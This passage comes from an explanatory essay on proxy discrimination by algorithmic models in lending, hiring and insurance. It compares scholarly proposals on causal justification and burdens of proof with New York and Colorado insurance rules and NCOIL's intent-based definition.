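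Many variables are partly a proxy and partly informative in their own right. ZIP codes are the standard example of a proxy for race, but Gillis notes that they probably also help predict default, since house prices rise and fall differently in different areas. She argues that in most cases we can't separate the two parts.

Gillis also objects that these explanations rest on intuition. Nobody has a good causal model of why borrowers default, so lenders and their critics rely on whatever sounds plausible. They can easily argue that people who repaid past debts on time will repay future ones. The time a person takes to complete an online loan application also predicts default, but it is much harder to interpret and may or may not be a proxy for a protected trait.

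Intuition can also mislead people about which variables are proxies. Gillis reports that ordinary mortgage application data identified Black borrowers more accurately than ZIP code areas did, but the accuracy scores in her text indicate the opposite, and she seems to have swapped them.

These are good reasons not to treat a plausible story as evidence that a variable is harmless, but weaker reasons to abandon the requirement. If a firm can't produce even a plausible story for one of its most important variables, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

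### Who has to prove what

Prince and Schwarcz's remedy shifts work to the firm, although they don't draft a new burden of proof or propose new rules for lawsuits. Where the law allows any variable it doesn't forbid, someone who objects to a variable normally has to show what is wrong with it. Under a causal requirement, the firm has to justify the variable, and may have to stop using it even if no one has shown that it causes harm.

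Grimmelmann and Westreich would shift the burden in court, and only in some cases. An American disparate impact case about employment has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is a business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by producing an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less harm. Grimmelmann and Westreich want the employer, at the second step, to explain why its model predicts job performance as well as show that it does.

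They make the case in a fictional court opinion from a state populated by talking animals, where a police department hires by algorithm and species counts as race. Two carnivorous officers have performance scores of 100 and 200, and two herbivores have 50 and 150. The model predicts each group's average, which is 150 for both carnivores and 100 for both herbivores. These predictions correlate with performance, but they give the department no information beyond an applicant's species. The department hires anyone with a predicted score of at least 120, so neither herbivore would get a job.

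In the opinion, the department can justify its model by explaining the most heavily weighted factors. Running speed is easy to explain, because officers chase suspects. To explain the model's use of applicants' favorite songs, the department would need something like evidence that fast music makes officers exercise more. The court wants a believable causal explanation that is backed by reasonable evidence and involves no protected trait. This standard is more demanding than Prince and Schwarcz's proposal, and it avoids the Huntington's problem. It would still have trouble with the shopping habit, which has a true explanation but an inflated weight.

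The employer must give this explanation only if it has delegated its selection procedure to an algorithmically derived model and the plaintiff has shown a disparate impact. Grimmelmann and Westreich put the burden on the employer because it has the data and the model, which rejected applicants lack. A court would not force the employer to reveal trade secrets by publishing its model, but an employer that kept its model secret could not use the model's accuracy as a defense. Their approach has some precedent in lending. In 1997 a federal bank regulator said that it would accept a variable as a business necessity if it was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

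For the plaintiff's final step, some scholars want to make firms search for less discriminatory models, because firms can do so more cheaply than plaintiffs. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the law professor Frank Fagan replies that a firm would then decide when to stop looking, and would have a strong incentive to stop early if it profits from discrimination. A court could require a reasonable search, but would have to examine the algorithm and the data to decide what was reasonable.

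Fagan would leave the burden on plaintiffs and give them a way to meet it. Each side builds a model, and both models are tested on data that resemble the firm's real applicants. The test data can be set aside or synthetic, and ideally neither side sees them while building its model. The winner is the model that achieves the firm's legitimate goal with the least reliance on proxies. Plaintiffs could also use this method against a committee of people whose reasoning nobody can inspect, by showing that an algorithm would have served the employer equally well with a smaller disparity.

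A court could adopt both proposals, since they concern different steps. But a firm could invent a causal story for its variables. Fagan describes a similar problem, in which a university chooses its students by a hidden process and then constructs an innocent-looking one that selects the same people. A contest on unseen data is harder to fake, so it seems the better test where plaintiffs can enter it. But few rejected applicants could afford to build a rival model. Fagan suggests that class actions, contingency fees or a philanthropist could pay for one, but concedes that arbitration agreements make it hard for employees to bring class actions.

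### New York and Colorado

New York's financial regulator warned life insurers about causation in January 2019, more than a year before Prince and Schwarcz's article appeared. Prince and Schwarcz say its circular letter created a causality requirement for external data, meaning data the insurer did not collect from the policyholder. They quote its warning that an insurer may break the law on unfair discrimination when "there is no demonstrable causal link" between a variable and mortality. A demonstrable link sounds stricter than the plausible explanation they recommend.

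The regulator issued broader guidance in July 2024 that applies to all insurers authorized in the state, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* (2024). In a draft that January, it had asked for an "intuitive, logical relationship", a phrase that the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) suggested clarifying with an existing definition of a "rational explanation". In the final letter, the regulator asks for a rational relationship between variables and risk, according to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* by Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024). Gillis worries about reliance on intuition, which the draft's wording made unusually explicit.

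The letter also directs insurers to check whether external data serve as a proxy for a protected class. If they find that the data correlate with one, they must decide whether a legitimate business necessity requires the data, according to Mayer Brown (2024). An insurer that finds a disproportionate adverse effect must look for a less discriminatory alternative. Consumer Reports describes New York as the first state to make that duty explicit. This makes the firm responsible for the search, which Fagan advises against.

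New York insurers already had some duty to justify how they classify customers. A state rating regulation, in the September 2024 version on Justia, requires them to establish a reasonable relationship between the characteristics of a class of customers and the hazard they insure. The duty to check for proxies matters because an accurate proxy might well pass that test.

The letter's disclosure rules are more modest than the remedy Prince and Schwarcz describe. Under the letter, insurers should tell people whether they use AI or data from outside vendors, and applicants may ask which specific data led to a decision (Phillips Lytle, 2024). These disclosures help an applicant correct a mistake, but they don't show how the model treats women or Black customers as a group.

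Colorado passed a law on insurers' use of external data in 2021. At the start of 2024, its rules prohibited unfair discrimination, but Sullivan & Cromwell noted that New York's draft went further by requiring a comprehensive assessment to show there was no such discrimination.

### A definition that requires intent

In December 2020 the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers that writes model insurance laws, held a hearing on how to define proxy discrimination and listed Prince as a speaker. In the slides for the talk, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince set out all five remedies and described proxy discrimination as either intentional or unintentional.

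The committee chose a narrower definition in March 2021. NCOIL (2021) defines proxy discrimination as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for race, color, creed, national origin or sexual orientation, in order to deny someone insurance or a better rate because of that trait. This definition excludes the case that most worries Prince and Schwarcz, in which an insurer's model finds a proxy without anyone intending it. The list also omits sex, disability and genetic information. NCOIL's chief executive told a Michigan legislator who asked about gender that the definition would cover an intentional substitute for it, but the text doesn't include gender.

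According to NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting Interim Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2021), the sponsors defended the intent requirement partly by citing the dictionary, arguing that "proxy" implies a deliberate grant of authority. But one of the definitions the chair read out was the statistical one, "something that you use to represent something else" in order to measure or calculate it, which doesn't require any intent to discriminate.

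Insurers' better argument was that a definition of proxy discrimination that didn't require intent would amount to a ban on disparate impact. Erin Collins, who spoke for an association of insurers, gave a hypothetical example in which women with some protected characteristic happened to drive two-year-old cars more often than other people. A disparate-impact test might then stop insurers from considering a car's age, and insurers would have to ask customers about the characteristic to run the test. Her objection about car age does not apply to proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it, because a newer car's safety features affect claims whoever is driving. Her objection about asking customers applies to any remedy that needs data on protected traits.

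The committee adopted the definition by seven votes to three. Kevin Cahill, a New York assemblyman, voted against it and cited a recent Iowa law review article on AI, evidently the one by Prince and Schwarcz, to support the view that proxy discrimination can be unintentional. NCOIL's executive committee later adopted the definition too, according to the *Rating Factor Resolution* (2021), but a model law binds insurers only in states that enact it.

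Other bodies had left intent out of their definitions. A comparison by NAIC (2021), the association of state insurance regulators, quotes a Federal Trade Commission formulation based on whether a variable acts "in whole or in part as a statistical proxy" for an excluded one, which could be tested with data. Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate, told the NCOIL committee that NCOIL's definition would make regulators prove intent before acting against practices they could already challenge. A state that enacted it would move the burden of proof away from the firm, whereas a causal requirement moves it onto the firm.
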